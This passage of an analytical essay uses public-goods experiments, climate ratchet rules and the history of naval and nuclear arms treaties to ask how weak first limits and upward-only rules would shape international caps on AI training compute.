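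The Beijing game is closer to an international treaty than the Brno experiment, because students in Brno gained nothing from each other's offsets. Abraham and colleagues chose the Brno design because a country's citizens do not benefit materially from their own climate sacrifices unless a large coalition makes them too. A compute limit binding both the United States and China would create such a coalition, with each country safer because of the other's restraint. Judging by the Beijing results, a weak limit of that kind might achieve very little, but it would not necessarily be worse than no limit.

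### Less effort now and a weaker limit later

People who worry about weak first limits often treat two claims as one. The first is that a weak limit reduces effort now. For example, a developer that would have stopped at 10^23 operations might train up to 10^24 once governments had approved that figure, or a company that tested all its models might stop testing those below a trigger threshold. The second is that a weak limit makes the next one looser than it would have been if there had been no first limit.

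The experiments moderately support the claim about present effort. Generous people in Brno and Beijing cut back when a low minimum applied, and Americans became less willing to go beyond a low pledge. Total effort fell in Brno and stayed flat in Beijing. Whether it falls depends on how many people were already doing more than the rule requires.

These studies offer almost no evidence for the claim about the next limit, because in none of them did people live under a first limit and then negotiate a second. In Beijing, 67 percent of players preferred a minimum of 2 tokens to none, and 88 percent preferred a minimum of 7 to none, but players with the minimum of 2 never had a chance to raise it to 7. Galbiati and Vertova (2008) come closer in *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games*, where they changed the minimum unexpectedly during the game. Raising it revived contributions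 for a while, so starting with a lower minimum did not prevent a higher one from working, at least temporarily. Lowering it did not alter the downward trend in contributions. But the researchers imposed the increase, so the result does not show whether players would have agreed to it. None of these minimums came with a rule that later ones must be stricter, which would give people a further reason to hold back.

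A proper test would give some groups a loose first limit, others a strict one and others none. After several periods, every group would negotiate a new limit with the same fallback if talks failed, so the first limit could influence the result only through judgment and expectations.

Reduced effort could push the next limit in either direction. Developers that have expanded up to the old ceiling have more to lose from a lower one and will lobby harder against it. But people who reduce their own efforts because they distrust others may want a stricter rule for everyone. In Brno, those who voted for the high minimum had given an average of 500 crowns when they were free to choose, while those who voted for the low one had given 226. The generous participants were the most inclined to reduce their giving, and they were also the main supporters of a higher minimum.

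### From survey answers and student contributions to governments

The pledge surveys measured opinions about an imagined future, and Tingley and Tomz analysed only people who passed checks showing they understood the scenario. Real voters pay less attention. In their work on shaming, they acknowledge that its effect would depend on whether the public hears the criticism, and they cite disagreement over how strongly public opinion on climate influences elected officials. All their participants were American. A government that does not depend on voters has less reason to fear how the public will react to a missed target, although it may still care what other governments think.

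Compute limits are also harder to grasp than emission cuts. Anyone can see that a 10 percent cut is less than a 25 percent pledge, but few voters would notice that a fixed compute ceiling allows more capable models as training methods improve. A public that judges its government by the signed number might be content with 10^24 for years, which would be an unintended form of underpledging.

The student experiments apply less directly to governments, which decide through officials who have budgets, advisers and some knowledge of what others are doing. That knowledge matters most if pessimism explains the fall in contributions. Abraham and colleagues suggest telling generous people, as soon as a minimum takes effect, what their neighbours actually give. A treaty could do this through inspections. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would learn from developers' reports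 how many training runs stay far below the ceiling. If it published that number, a cautious government would have less reason to assume that everyone else was training up to the limit.

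## Rules that allow only tightening, and why parties then start low

In most of the experiments on minimum contributions, people who gave generously in one round could give less in the next. Some agreements remove that freedom with a ratchet rule, which forbids parties to make later commitments weaker than earlier ones or requires them to make each one stronger. The best-known example is Article 4.3 of the *Paris Agreement*, adopted under the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC). Countries submit new climate pledges every five years, and each new pledge "will represent a progression beyond" the country's current one.

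A UN working group predicted that rules permitting only tightening would allow an "upward spiral of ambition over time". Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, tested whether such rules might do the opposite. A government that can never weaken a pledge has a reason to start with a low one. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

### From Soviet factories to treaties

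Gallier and Sturm trace the idea to Berliner's 1957 book on factory managers in the Soviet Union. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, describes how planners raised a factory's later targets once it had met or exceeded its plan. Suppose a factory can produce 120 tons a year, its target is 100, and the manager earns a bonus for every ton above the target. If each year's output becomes the next year's target, the bonuses over three years add up to the last year's output minus 100. The manager earns the same total for producing 120 tons every year as for producing 100, 100 and then 120, but the second option takes less work. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled this choice over many periods, with the manager weighing the reward for good performance now against the tougher targets that follow.

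The same problem arises in market economies. Gallier and Sturm describe Amano and Ohashi's study of a Japanese rule on televisions. Sets sold in a future target year had to be at least as energy efficient as the most efficient set sold in the base year, and manufacturers responded by holding back on efficiency. AI companies might similarly hold back on safety if regulators based future requirements on what the most careful developer does today.

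Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found that workers in a laboratory experiment also held back, but labour market competition nearly eliminated the effect. This remedy is hard to apply to a treaty that needs both the United States and China.

Unlike a Soviet manager, who hides how much the factory can produce from planners who would demand more, a government that sets its own climate pledge has no planner above it. It pledges less than it could mainly because it does not know what other countries will do.

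### A two-period example

Suppose a government wants to cut emissions by 30 percent if other countries do the same, and not at all if they don't. In the first period it trusts them and wants the 30 percent cut. It also sees an even chance that they won't follow through, in which case it would want no cut in the second period. Assume the harm from a wrong target grows with the square of the error, so missing by 20 percentage points is four times as bad as missing by 10.

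Without a ratchet rule, the government pledges 30 percent and drops to zero if the others fail to follow. With the rule, it cannot go below its first pledge, *x*, so it chooses the *x* that minimises

(30 − *x*)² + ½*x*².

The first term is the harm from doing less than it wants now. The second is the harm from being stuck with *x* if the others let it down, weighted by the 50 percent chance that they do. The sum is smallest at a pledge of 20 percent, which gives 300, compared with 450 for a pledge of 30 percent.

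| | First pledge | Second pledge if others follow | Second pledge if they do not | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30 | 30 | 0 | 45 |
| Ratchet rule | 20 | 30 | 20 | 45 |

The government starts lower under the rule, but its average total is the same because the rule also prevents it from dropping to zero. If being stuck with a cut while others do nothing feels twice as bad, the second term becomes *x*², the best first pledge falls to 15, and the average total falls to 37.5. The rule itself therefore creates the incentive to start low, but its effect on the total depends on how much the government dislikes being exploited.

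### What happened in Magdeburg

Gallier and Sturm tested the rule with 340 participants in Magdeburg, Germany, in 85 fixed groups of four. Each group played five separate games of five periods. In every period, each player divided 100 units between a private account and a common pot. A unit in the pot earned every group member one point. Each additional unit a player kept was worth less, falling to about 4.0 points for the tenth and 1.0 for the eighty-fifth, so a selfish player would keep 85 units and give 15. The whole group together earned four points from a unit in the pot, so it did best if everyone kept 10 and gave 90. Over a game, each player would earn 1,510 points if everyone did this and 947.5 if all were selfish.

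In the baseline, players could give any amount in any period. Under weak ratcheting, they had to give at least as much as in the previous period, and under strong ratcheting they had to give more. The minimum returned to zero at the start of each new game. Neither rule should change the total of 75 units that purely selfish players give. They would give 15 units in every period under weak ratcheting and 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 under strong ratcheting.

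The table converts the results that Gallier and Sturm report into units given.

| Version | Average gift in first period | Average gift in last period | Group total over five periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 | 36 | 897 |
| Weak ratcheting | 23 | 39 | 635 |
| Strong ratcheting | 23 | 38 | 604 |

Gifts rose under both rules, and by much more than strong ratcheting required, but they ended only slightly above the baseline. This did not make up for the low start, and group totals were 29 and 33 percent below the baseline. The two ratchet rules did not differ measurably from each other, which suggests that the ban on lowering gifts caused the loss and the duty to increase them added little to it.

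In the first period of the first game, players gave an average of 58 units in the baseline but only 31 or 32 under the rules, so they seem to have foreseen the problem. Experience then made them more careful. Under the rules, players who had given more than the rest of their group in one game gave less in the next than other players with a similar record did. The baseline showed no clear effect of this kind. Gallier and Sturm attribute the low starts to fear of exploitation. A baseline player who gives 60 and sees the others giving 20 can drop to 20 in the next period, but under a ratchet rule that player has to keep giving at least 60 until the game ends.

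Gallier and Sturm acknowledge that their players were identical, could not negotiate, and could not choose the rule. The players also had to comply, whereas governments can leave an agreement. Being able to leave makes a high first pledge less risky for a government, but it also makes other governments' pledges less reliable.

### Adding a common minimum

In *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (2022), Alt, Gallier and colleagues tried to make a high start safer. Before each game, every player proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest of the four proposals became the group's minimum for the first period. Weak ratcheting applied from then on.

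If this minimum is binding, nobody loses by proposing the group's ideal of 90. Suppose three players propose 40, 60 and 90. The minimum will be 40 if the fourth player proposes 90, but a proposal of 30 would lower it to 30 for everyone, including the three players whose gifts benefit the fourth.

Players gave an average of 44 units without any rule, 33 with weak ratcheting alone and 52 with a binding minimum. The binding minimum therefore more than offset the ratchet effect, although its lead over having no rule was only weakly significant. Groups needed time to learn to use the binding minimum. Their cooperation rose over the five games, while it fell in the other versions.

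When the minimum was only a recommendation, players gave 41 units. Alt and colleagues conclude that a non-binding minimum does not counteract the ratchet effect, but that version had only 18 groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The way cooperation broke down is better evidence against recommendations. In the first game, groups with a recommended minimum did about as well as those with a binding one. For each member who then fell short of the recommendation, the group's next minimum was about six units lower, mainly because members who had initially complied proposed lower minimums.

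Alt and colleagues doubt that sovereign states would accept a binding minimum. The Paris rule has been weak in practice. They report that more than half of the updated pledges at the time of the 2021 Glasgow climate conference did not meet its requirement to go further.

### Small steps that cannot be undone

These results seem to conflict with Schelling's advice that parties who distrust each other should divide a large commitment into small ones, each conditional on the other side having kept the last. A client who pays a builder in ten instalments, each after a finished part of the house, never has more than about a tenth of the price at risk. Both sides can build trust at little risk, and either can stop. This argument does not require reversible steps, since the client cannot take back an instalment the builder has earned.

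Experiments on upward-only pledges have supported Schelling, including two that Gallier and Sturm describe. Dorsey (1992) let players change their pledges continuously during each period, and only the pledge in place at the end counted. Players gave more when they could only raise their pledges than when they could also lower them. Kurzban and colleagues (2001) found the same, especially when players could see only the lowest pledge in their group. A likely reason is that a pledge is weak evidence of a player's intentions if the player can withdraw it at the last second.

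In a third experiment, by Ye and colleagues (2020), players earned a bonus if everyone in the group contributed a required amount. Groups did especially well when the requirement started low and rose gradually. But the experimenters had set the later requirements in advance, so a player could not get an easier requirement next time by giving less now.

*More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) tested the effects of small steps and the ratchet rule separately. Its 368 participants played five rounds in groups of four. Each player had 100 units per round, and each unit put in the common pot paid 0.5 to every member. Players in some groups made one decision per round, while players in others made five, adding to what they had already put in the pot. Half of the groups in each version also had a ratchet rule, under which a player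 had to give at least as much as in the previous round.

| Decisions per round | Ratchet rule | Average gift, first round | Average gift, last round | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | no | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| One | yes | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Five | no | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Five | yes | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

Dividing the decision into five nearly doubled contributions. The ratchet rule lowered starting contributions in both versions but did not significantly change the average, which resembles the first case in the two-period example. With five decisions, players could give a little, see what the others did, and then give more, and few ended up far above or below the rest of their group. In groups without a ratchet rule, the difference between a player's gift and the average of the others spanned about 6 units for the middle half of players, compared with 35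 units when there was only one decision.

In groups without the rule, players who had given more than the others cut their next gift by about 17 units, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6. A ratchet rule prevents these cuts, which explains why gifts did not collapse under it. The researchers simulated groups in which half the players never gave anything and the other half responded to what the rest did. In these simulations, the rule broke even when the cooperative players started at about 41 percent of their usual level. The real players started close to that, at 45 percent.

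This may also explain why the rule did more harm in the earlier experiment. Baseline gifts in that experiment fell only from 52 to 36 units, partly because even a selfish player would give 15. In the 2024 experiment they fell from 46 to 11, so preventing the decline did more good.

### Why upward-only pledges helped in some experiments and not in others

In Dorsey's experiment, a player who pledged 50 units risked 50 units, because every period started afresh. In a five-period game with a ratchet rule, a first gift of 50 commits the player to giving at least 250 in total. The upward-only rule makes a small step credible in Dorsey's experiment, but under the ratchet it multiplies the amount a player commits with that step. The groups that made five decisions per round show the same contrast. Their members could not take back what they had given within a round, with or without the ratchet rule,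 and this went together with more cooperation, while a minimum that carried over to the next round lowered first contributions.

The experiments also differ in how quickly players could respond to each other. Dorsey's players could stop raising their pledges as soon as they saw that others were not raising theirs. Under a ratchet rule with one decision per round, players saw what others had done only after committing themselves.

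A treaty limit on computation is closer to the case in which the rule did not help. A government that accepts a ceiling gives up larger training runs in every year that the ceiling applies, and may wait years for the next review. The ceiling could work more like Schelling's instalments if governments reviewed it often and lowered it a little each time, after checking that the others had complied. However, participants in the 2024 experiment made their five decisions within a session of about an hour, so the result may not extend to annual conferences. Frequent reviews could also have a drawback if earlier numbers distort estimates most when they are recent, as the art auctions suggested.

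### Approving pledges before they take effect

Another way to make a generous first offer safe is to have it take effect only if others offer enough in return. In Lippert and Tremewan's *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (2021), pairs of players pledged up to 12 units each to a common pot, and every unit in the pot paid 0.75 to each player. The pledges took effect only if both players then approved them. In the simplest version, if either refused, each kept 12 units.

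Players pledged 7.6 units on average, although self-interested players would be expected to pledge at most 2. Seventy percent of pairs approved the result. Counting rejected pledges as zero, players gave 5.5 units, compared with 2.6 in a game without approval. They also earned about 10 percent more and kept cooperating for all 20 rounds. Lippert and Tremewan suggest that the approval stage let people who were willing to cooperate find out, without risk, whether their partner was too. Players could also punish a low offer by rejecting it, even if accepting it would have earned them more.

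The theory under test had predicted such gains only if players were uncertain what they would receive after a rejection. In a version with that uncertainty, earnings rose about as much as in the simplest version, but contributions declined over time.

Approval seems to work only if it carries this power to cancel a deal. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) reports an experiment in which 195 students, in groups of five, set a joint target, made non-binding pledges and then contributed. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Grading raised targets and pledges, but contributions rose by at most 19 percent, a difference that may have been due to chance.

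Neither experiment had a ratchet rule. Players in the first experiment changed partners every round and could always pledge less. Approval would protect a government from another's poor opening offer, but not from cheating discovered three years later. To cover that risk, the ratchet rule would have to let a government loosen its limit when inspectors found a serious breach by another government.

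### Announcing in advance that a limit will only tighten

If each government chose its own compute limit, an announcement that limits could only tighten would probably make the first limits looser. Like the players in Magdeburg, cautious governments could not reduce their commitments if others did less than they had hoped. Later rounds might make up for the loose start, as they did in the 2024 experiment, or they might not, as in the earlier one. Even if they did, the delay would matter if a model from the first years did irreversible harm.

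The risk is smaller if all parties accept the same ceiling and inspectors can enforce it. In that case, a government that agrees to 10^24 operations also binds its rivals to that figure, much as the binding minimum did in the experiment by Alt and colleagues. It may still prefer a loose start if it doubts it will want the limit later, for example because tests might show larger models are safe.

If parties can change a permanent treaty only by consensus, a rule that allows only tightening adds little to a common ceiling. Any party can already veto an increase, and if all the parties wanted an increase, they could also abolish the rule. The rule has more effect where a majority can raise the limit or where each country sets its own.

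People may also resist going backwards without a rule. Gallier, Kesternich and colleagues point out in *Ratchet up or down* that the Paris Agreement legally allows a country to weaken its pledge, although other countries would probably object strongly. In their experiment with 139 members of UN youth associations from 51 countries, some groups started with 40 percent of everyone's money already in a common pot. Players could add to it or take out their own share. Most took nothing out, and the average player ended with 13.8 tokens in the pot, compared with 7.0 in groups that started from zero. However, they added only 4.6 new tokens, compared with 7.0 in the other groups, so the existing level protected what was there but slightly weakened the effort to go further. The players made only one decision and had not chosen the starting level, so they could not set it low. If governments are similarly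 reluctant to weaken a treaty ceiling, they could leave out the ratchet rule, and with it the reason to start with a loose limit, without expecting every later review to undo the limit.

Governments that do want to announce tightening could fix the path in advance instead of tying each limit to the previous one. Under a schedule that halves a common ceiling every two years, no party can lighten its later duties by doing less now, as in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. A reluctant government would instead ask for a higher starting point or a slower schedule in the original negotiation. But that negotiation would cover the whole path, so the others could refuse a loose start unless the later cuts were large.

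Because training methods keep improving, a rule that a compute threshold may never rise would still let the limit on capability loosen. A rule that the threshold must fall would tighten that limit only if the threshold fell faster than the computation needed for a given capability. A government would have a further reason to set a trigger threshold high from the beginning if it could not raise the threshold later, even if cheaper computing brought many small developers above it.

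## Arms treaties: naval ratios, warhead ceilings and the nuclear test limit

Researchers can have students play the same game in a laboratory with and without a first limit, but governments have negotiated each arms treaty only once. To judge how an earlier limit influenced a treaty, researchers have to rely on what delegations asked for and what they signed.

If an old limit does exert this pull, we would expect delegations to start from it, perhaps even on a question it was not chosen for. We would also expect them to keep it after their interests have changed, or after it has stopped being the fallback if talks fail. When they negotiate anew and change the number, the keep-or-jump prediction is that they will skip nearby values and choose another number that stands out.

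The rival explanation is that the parties keep a limit only because it still suits their interests. The two explanations can be told apart when a government's needs change but its proposals do not, or when delegations rely on a number that has no legal force. Opening positions are useful evidence, but the records are patchy. Some come from telegrams that a foreign government secretly read at the time, and others from negotiators' memories years later.

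### A ratio for battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships, at a cost that strained all three. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed ending this race at a conference that opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. Under his plan, as The Spectator (1921) summarised it a week later, the three navies would scrap 66 capital ships, the largest class of warship, and build no more for ten years. After that, Britain and the United States could each have up to 500,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 300,000. This 5:5:3 ratio would give Japan 60 percent of the tonnage allowed to either of the others.

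In *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021), the historian Tadashi Nakatani writes that Hughes lowered an "anchor" for the whole conference. Japan tried to replace it with its own figures, arguing that the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan were 147:100:70.5. Japanese officers had calculated that they needed a navy at least 70 percent as strong as an opponent's to win a war in the western Pacific. American officers had concluded much the same, which is why their government wanted Japan to have less.

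Both sides claimed to describe the fleets as they were, but they measured them differently. According to a November 1921 press report in the National Library of New Zealand's archive, the American figures counted a half-finished ship at half its tonnage. On that basis, Japan's fleet was closer to 50 percent of the American fleet than to 60 percent.

The ratio stayed the same despite a dispute over individual ships. Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list. In an official statement printed in the National Library of New Zealand's *Smaller Navies*, Hughes explained that the United States would complete two nearly finished ships and scrap two older ones to preserve the ratio. Britain was allowed to build two new ships. The final totals, which EBSCO gives as 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan, were all 5 percent above Hughes's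 opening figures. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, the delegates had accepted 5:5:3 by 30 November and were deadlocked only over how to define it.

Japan accepted the ratio mainly for practical rather than psychological reasons. Its chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, overruled his naval advisers because he wanted good relations with Washington and thought Japan could not afford a naval arms race. He also obtained a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands. But Hughes's opening proposal determined what the delegates argued about, and they found it easier to add ships than to change the ratio.

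### Applying the ratio to cruisers

The Washington treaty set no total for cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and a new race to build cruisers began. An attempt to limit them at Geneva failed in 1927. When the same powers met in London in January 1930, the 60 percent ratio had no legal force for these ships. It may have influenced the talks, but not as the rule that would apply if they failed.

The United States and Britain nevertheless arrived convinced that it applied to cruisers and smaller ships as well, according to the historian Peter Mauch in *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*. Japan again began from 70 percent. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* records a cabinet decision of 26 November 1929 to demand 70 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in all the smaller ships taken together, and 78,000 tons of submarines.

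British codebreakers read most of the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so the bargaining is unusually well documented. On 8 February, the navy ministry in Tokyo complained that the Americans were offering to build fewer heavy cruisers only to strengthen their case for holding Japan to 60 percent. Japanese officers disagreed over whether 70 percent was negotiable. One group argued that even a fleet at 70 percent would not defeat an industrial power like the United States, and that an unlimited arms race would leave Japan worse off. The other preferred no treaty to anything less than 70 percent.

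The compromise of 13 March gave each side its preferred ratio in at least one category. Japan accepted 60 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers and received 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Its total for the smaller ships came to 69.75 percent of the American total. The Japanese delegates told Tokyo that the Americans had practically conceded 70 percent and were stopping just below it to avoid appearing to surrender. They also expected to keep at least 70 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers until the next conference, despite the treaty's 60 percent ratio.

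The limits for separate types of ship were 60, 70 and 100 percent, all prominent figures, as the keep-or-jump prediction requires. The total of 69.75 percent makes sense only because everyone was watching 70. The rival explanation also has some support, since the American navy wanted a wide margin in cruisers for the same reason as in battleships. But if 60 percent had been a strict military requirement, the United States could hardly have accepted nearly 70 overall. It seems to have held on to 60 partly because that ratio already applied to battleships.

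### From 70 percent to parity

In 1921, Kato told the Washington conference that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to the British or American one, The Spectator reported. In September 1934, Foreign Minister Koki Hirota still said that Japan had "no intention whatever" of building one, according to *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*. But when the delegations met in London on 24 October, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", meaning the same maximum tonnage for every treaty power. The American government had known since early September that the demand was coming, according to the World War II Multimedia Database.

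Japan went from asking for 70 percent to asking for 100 without proposing 75 or 80 in the negotiations. If Hirota meant what he said, the government cared more about formal equality than about building the ships. A ratio in between would have allowed Japan more ships but not equality.

As in 1921, the Americans offered to lower the totals but keep the 5:5:3 ratio. Roosevelt told his chief delegate, Norman Davis, to propose a 20 percent cut for everyone. The State Department's instructions ruled out any treaty that raised Japan's ratio, apart from minor adjustments between types of ship.

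On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, though the limits would remain in force until the end of 1936, according to the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934). Two days earlier, in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934), the American ambassador in Tokyo had urged his government to maintain the present ratio "regardless of cost", even once no treaty required it. The United States had not built up to its own limit, so the actual fleets did not yet match the ratio he was defending. Grew's reasons were strategic, chiefly the ambitions of Japan's military. He also guessed that Japan could not afford a race and would offer a compromise once it saw that the Americans were firm.

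Japan did not compromise, and the Americans gave their final answer at the conference's meeting of 15 January 1936. Davis, the chairman of the American delegation, argued that equal navies would not provide equal security (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). He said Japan had fewer distant possessions to protect and a strong defensive position, so an equal Japanese fleet would dominate its own part of the ocean. He added that "it is not possible to change geography" and that the old ratio balanced these differences.

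This is a participant's own statement of the rival explanation, that the ratio should stay because the facts behind it had not changed. Geography can explain why the United States wanted a larger fleet than Japan's, but not why the ratio was 60 percent rather than 55 or 65. The strategic case and the old number's prominence probably reinforced each other.

Japan then left the conference. On 25 March 1936, Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty that set no total tonnages or ratios. Italy did not sign at the time. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told the Senate that only Britain and the United States had been willing to continue the old system. He said opponents had denounced the Washington treaty as too rigid, and he hoped a looser one would last longer.

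Keep-or-jump describes the proposals well, since one side proposed keeping Japan at 60 percent and the other proposed 100. But they reached no agreement, so the ratio system ended instead of moving to a new number. The outcome also resembles the Munich experiment on renegotiation, in which sellers who had accepted a low first price later demanded much more. Many Japanese officers had resented 60 percent from the start, and a loyal minister held them to it only temporarily. A ceiling on AI training that allowed some countries more computation than others could create a similar grievance.

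### Vladivostok and the first equal ceiling

In 1972, the first American–Soviet limits on long-range nuclear weapons froze the two arsenals roughly as they stood. The Defense Department's history lists 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The Americans accepted the lower number because their missiles and bombers carried more warheads. Senator Henry Jackson then secured an amendment demanding that no future treaty leave the United States with lower levels than the Soviet Union, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

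The next round therefore did not start from the 1972 figures. In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on equal ceilings. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* lists 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could carry several independently aimed warheads. Equality was the most obvious replacement for two unequal numbers, and a powerful senator had asked for it.

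The ceiling in the Vladivostok accord was high. The *Daedalus* article *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* judged that the accord put no substantial controls on existing or planned weapons, although it settled several old disputes. Firmage and Henry, in *Vladivostok and Beyond*, thought its main achievement was to set an overall ceiling on delivery vehicles at all. Both judgments are consistent with the view that a first limit is worth having as a baseline, provided that the parties later tighten it.

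In March 1977, President Jimmy Carter's new administration proposed cutting the ceiling in one step, from the 2,400 agreed at Vladivostok to between 1,800 and 2,000. The Soviet government rejected this as a departure from what Brezhnev and Ford had agreed. Vladivostok was only an agreement in principle, with no legal force, so the 2,400 limit would not have applied automatically if the talks failed. The Soviet leaders may still have felt entitled to it, much as Hart and Moore would predict. But they also had more launchers than the Americans and would have had to scrap more of them, so a deep cut would have been unwelcome even if no earlier number had been agreed.

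SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979, sets a ceiling of 2,400, the Vladivostok figure, and lowers it to 2,250 from January 1981 (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). Under the keep-or-jump prediction, a cut like this, of about 6 percent to a figure with no special prominence, should be rare.

### How the ceilings fell to 1,550

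The later treaties went much further, and they also changed what the number counted.

| Agreement | Launchers and bombers, each side | Warheads, each side | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladivostok, 1974 | 2,400 | no total | agreement in principle |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400, then 2,250 | no total | never in force |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 | 6,000 | in force 1994 to 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | no limit | 1,700 to 2,200 | in force 2003 to 2011 |
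| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed | 1,550 deployed | in force 2011 to 2026 |

START I counted each missile of a given type as carrying a set number of warheads, whatever it actually carried. The Moscow Treaty counted warheads ready for use, and the Arms Control Association notes that it did not require either side to destroy any delivery vehicles. New START counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles, but counted each bomber as one warhead even if it could carry many more. The fall in the warhead limit from 6,000 to 1,550 therefore does not measure exactly how much the arsenals shrank.

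This record supports the view that a first limit serves as a baseline better than the naval record does. Between Vladivostok and New START, the ceiling on launchers and bombers fell by about 70 percent. The high opening figure did not stop later governments from cutting far below it, but the earlier agreement did not bring about the cuts by itself. According to Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974), the two leaders had promised to begin talks on possible reductions no later than 1980–1981. The first treaty with deep cuts came a decade later, as the Cold War ended and both governments came to want smaller and cheaper forces.

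The record on keep-or-jump is mixed. The fall from 6,000 warheads to a range of 1,700 to 2,200 was a large step, although that range is hardly a single prominent point. In July 2009, Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev announced that the new ceiling would lie between 1,500 and 1,675, and their negotiators settled on 1,550. The top of the 2009 range was just under 1,700, the bottom of the Moscow Treaty's range, so the two sides seem to have started from the old limit and moved a little below it. Neither 1,675 nor 1,550 is a prominent number, so the version of the prediction that applies to fresh rounds of bargaining failed here.

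Two things may explain the difference from the naval talks. Each side was already retiring old weapons, so it could judge a proposed ceiling against its own plans and had less need for a number that both would find obvious. The sides had also settled the most sensitive question, their relative rank, by agreeing to equal limits, so small changes in the common ceiling did not affect it.

### After New START expired

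New START lapsed on 5 February 2026, a rare case of a limit losing its legal force while the same two governments still have the weapons it covered. Russia had already suspended its participation, including inspections, in 2023, but said it would stay within the ceilings.

Russia offered to observe the warhead limit for one more year if the United States did the same. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Washington was not interested and wanted a better agreement that included China. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, citing the Russian broadcaster RT, says that Moscow received no answer. *(Just Like) New START is Over*, by the American analysts Lewis and Stein (2026), mentioned a reported handshake deal two days after the treaty expired. Under the deal, the two sides would do nothing drastic for six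 months while they discussed a successor. Lewis and Stein saw little agreement on what the successor would contain.

Those talks seem to have produced little by the summer. In July, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva blamed Washington for the treaty's expiry, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). He said the United States had declared that it was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently its ability to expand its deployed arsenal quickly. When the six months ended in August, a source told Kommersant that the two governments were not discussing the subject and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

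In October, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for urgent talks, which he said would have to take account of British and French weapons. President Donald Trump said he was willing to discuss the matter with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. In November, the three met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*. Their agreement leaves open what any new ceiling would be.

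Most of these accounts come from Russian officials or Russian media, which have an interest in presenting Moscow as the reasonable side. With that caution, the old number clearly shaped Russia's proposal, because Russia asked to keep the same limit in the interim though it was no longer legally bound by it. A wish to avoid an expensive race would explain why Russia wanted some limit, and the old one was the easiest to propose because both sides already knew how to count under it.

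According to Kommersant, the American objection was mainly about who would be bound, so it is weak evidence of whether Washington would open from 1,550 in a new negotiation. Bringing in China would make the figure less suitable. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, and a common ceiling of 1,550 would let it build up, as the common upper limit would have let Japan do. Beijing could see a lower ceiling for China alone as the Japanese navy saw 5:5:3. It is too early to say whether the keep-or-jump prediction holds, though Russia's offer to keep the old number fits it and nobody has publicly settled on another.

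### How the superpowers arrived at 150 kilotons

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions everywhere except underground. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit the size of underground tests, measured in kilotons. A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

The opening positions were far apart. Timerbaev, who negotiated for the Soviet side, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that his country's weapons agencies wanted a yearly quota of one or two tests above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. He says the delegation dropped the idea because it would have needed intrusive monitoring and because a megaton threshold would have been hard to defend in public. The American military wanted a threshold of 600 kilotons, a former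 aide to Henry Kissinger told Timerbaev ten years later. An American general, Graves, remembered a proposal for only 50 kilotons, which the weapons laboratories opposed because it would have made it harder to improve designs.

Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that each side waited for the other to name a figure, while it became clear that the Americans would end up between 100 and 200 kilotons. The negotiators completed the text and left a blank for the number.

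The aide's account of how the leaders filled the blank is second-hand, though Timerbaev considered it fairly reliable. Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had agreed on 200 kilotons. Kissinger then decided this was too high, and at the summit President Richard Nixon proposed 150. Brezhnev withdrew with two colleagues and came back willing to accept that limit. Gromyko objected that the Americans had already agreed to 200, but the Soviet premier told him to sit down and listen.

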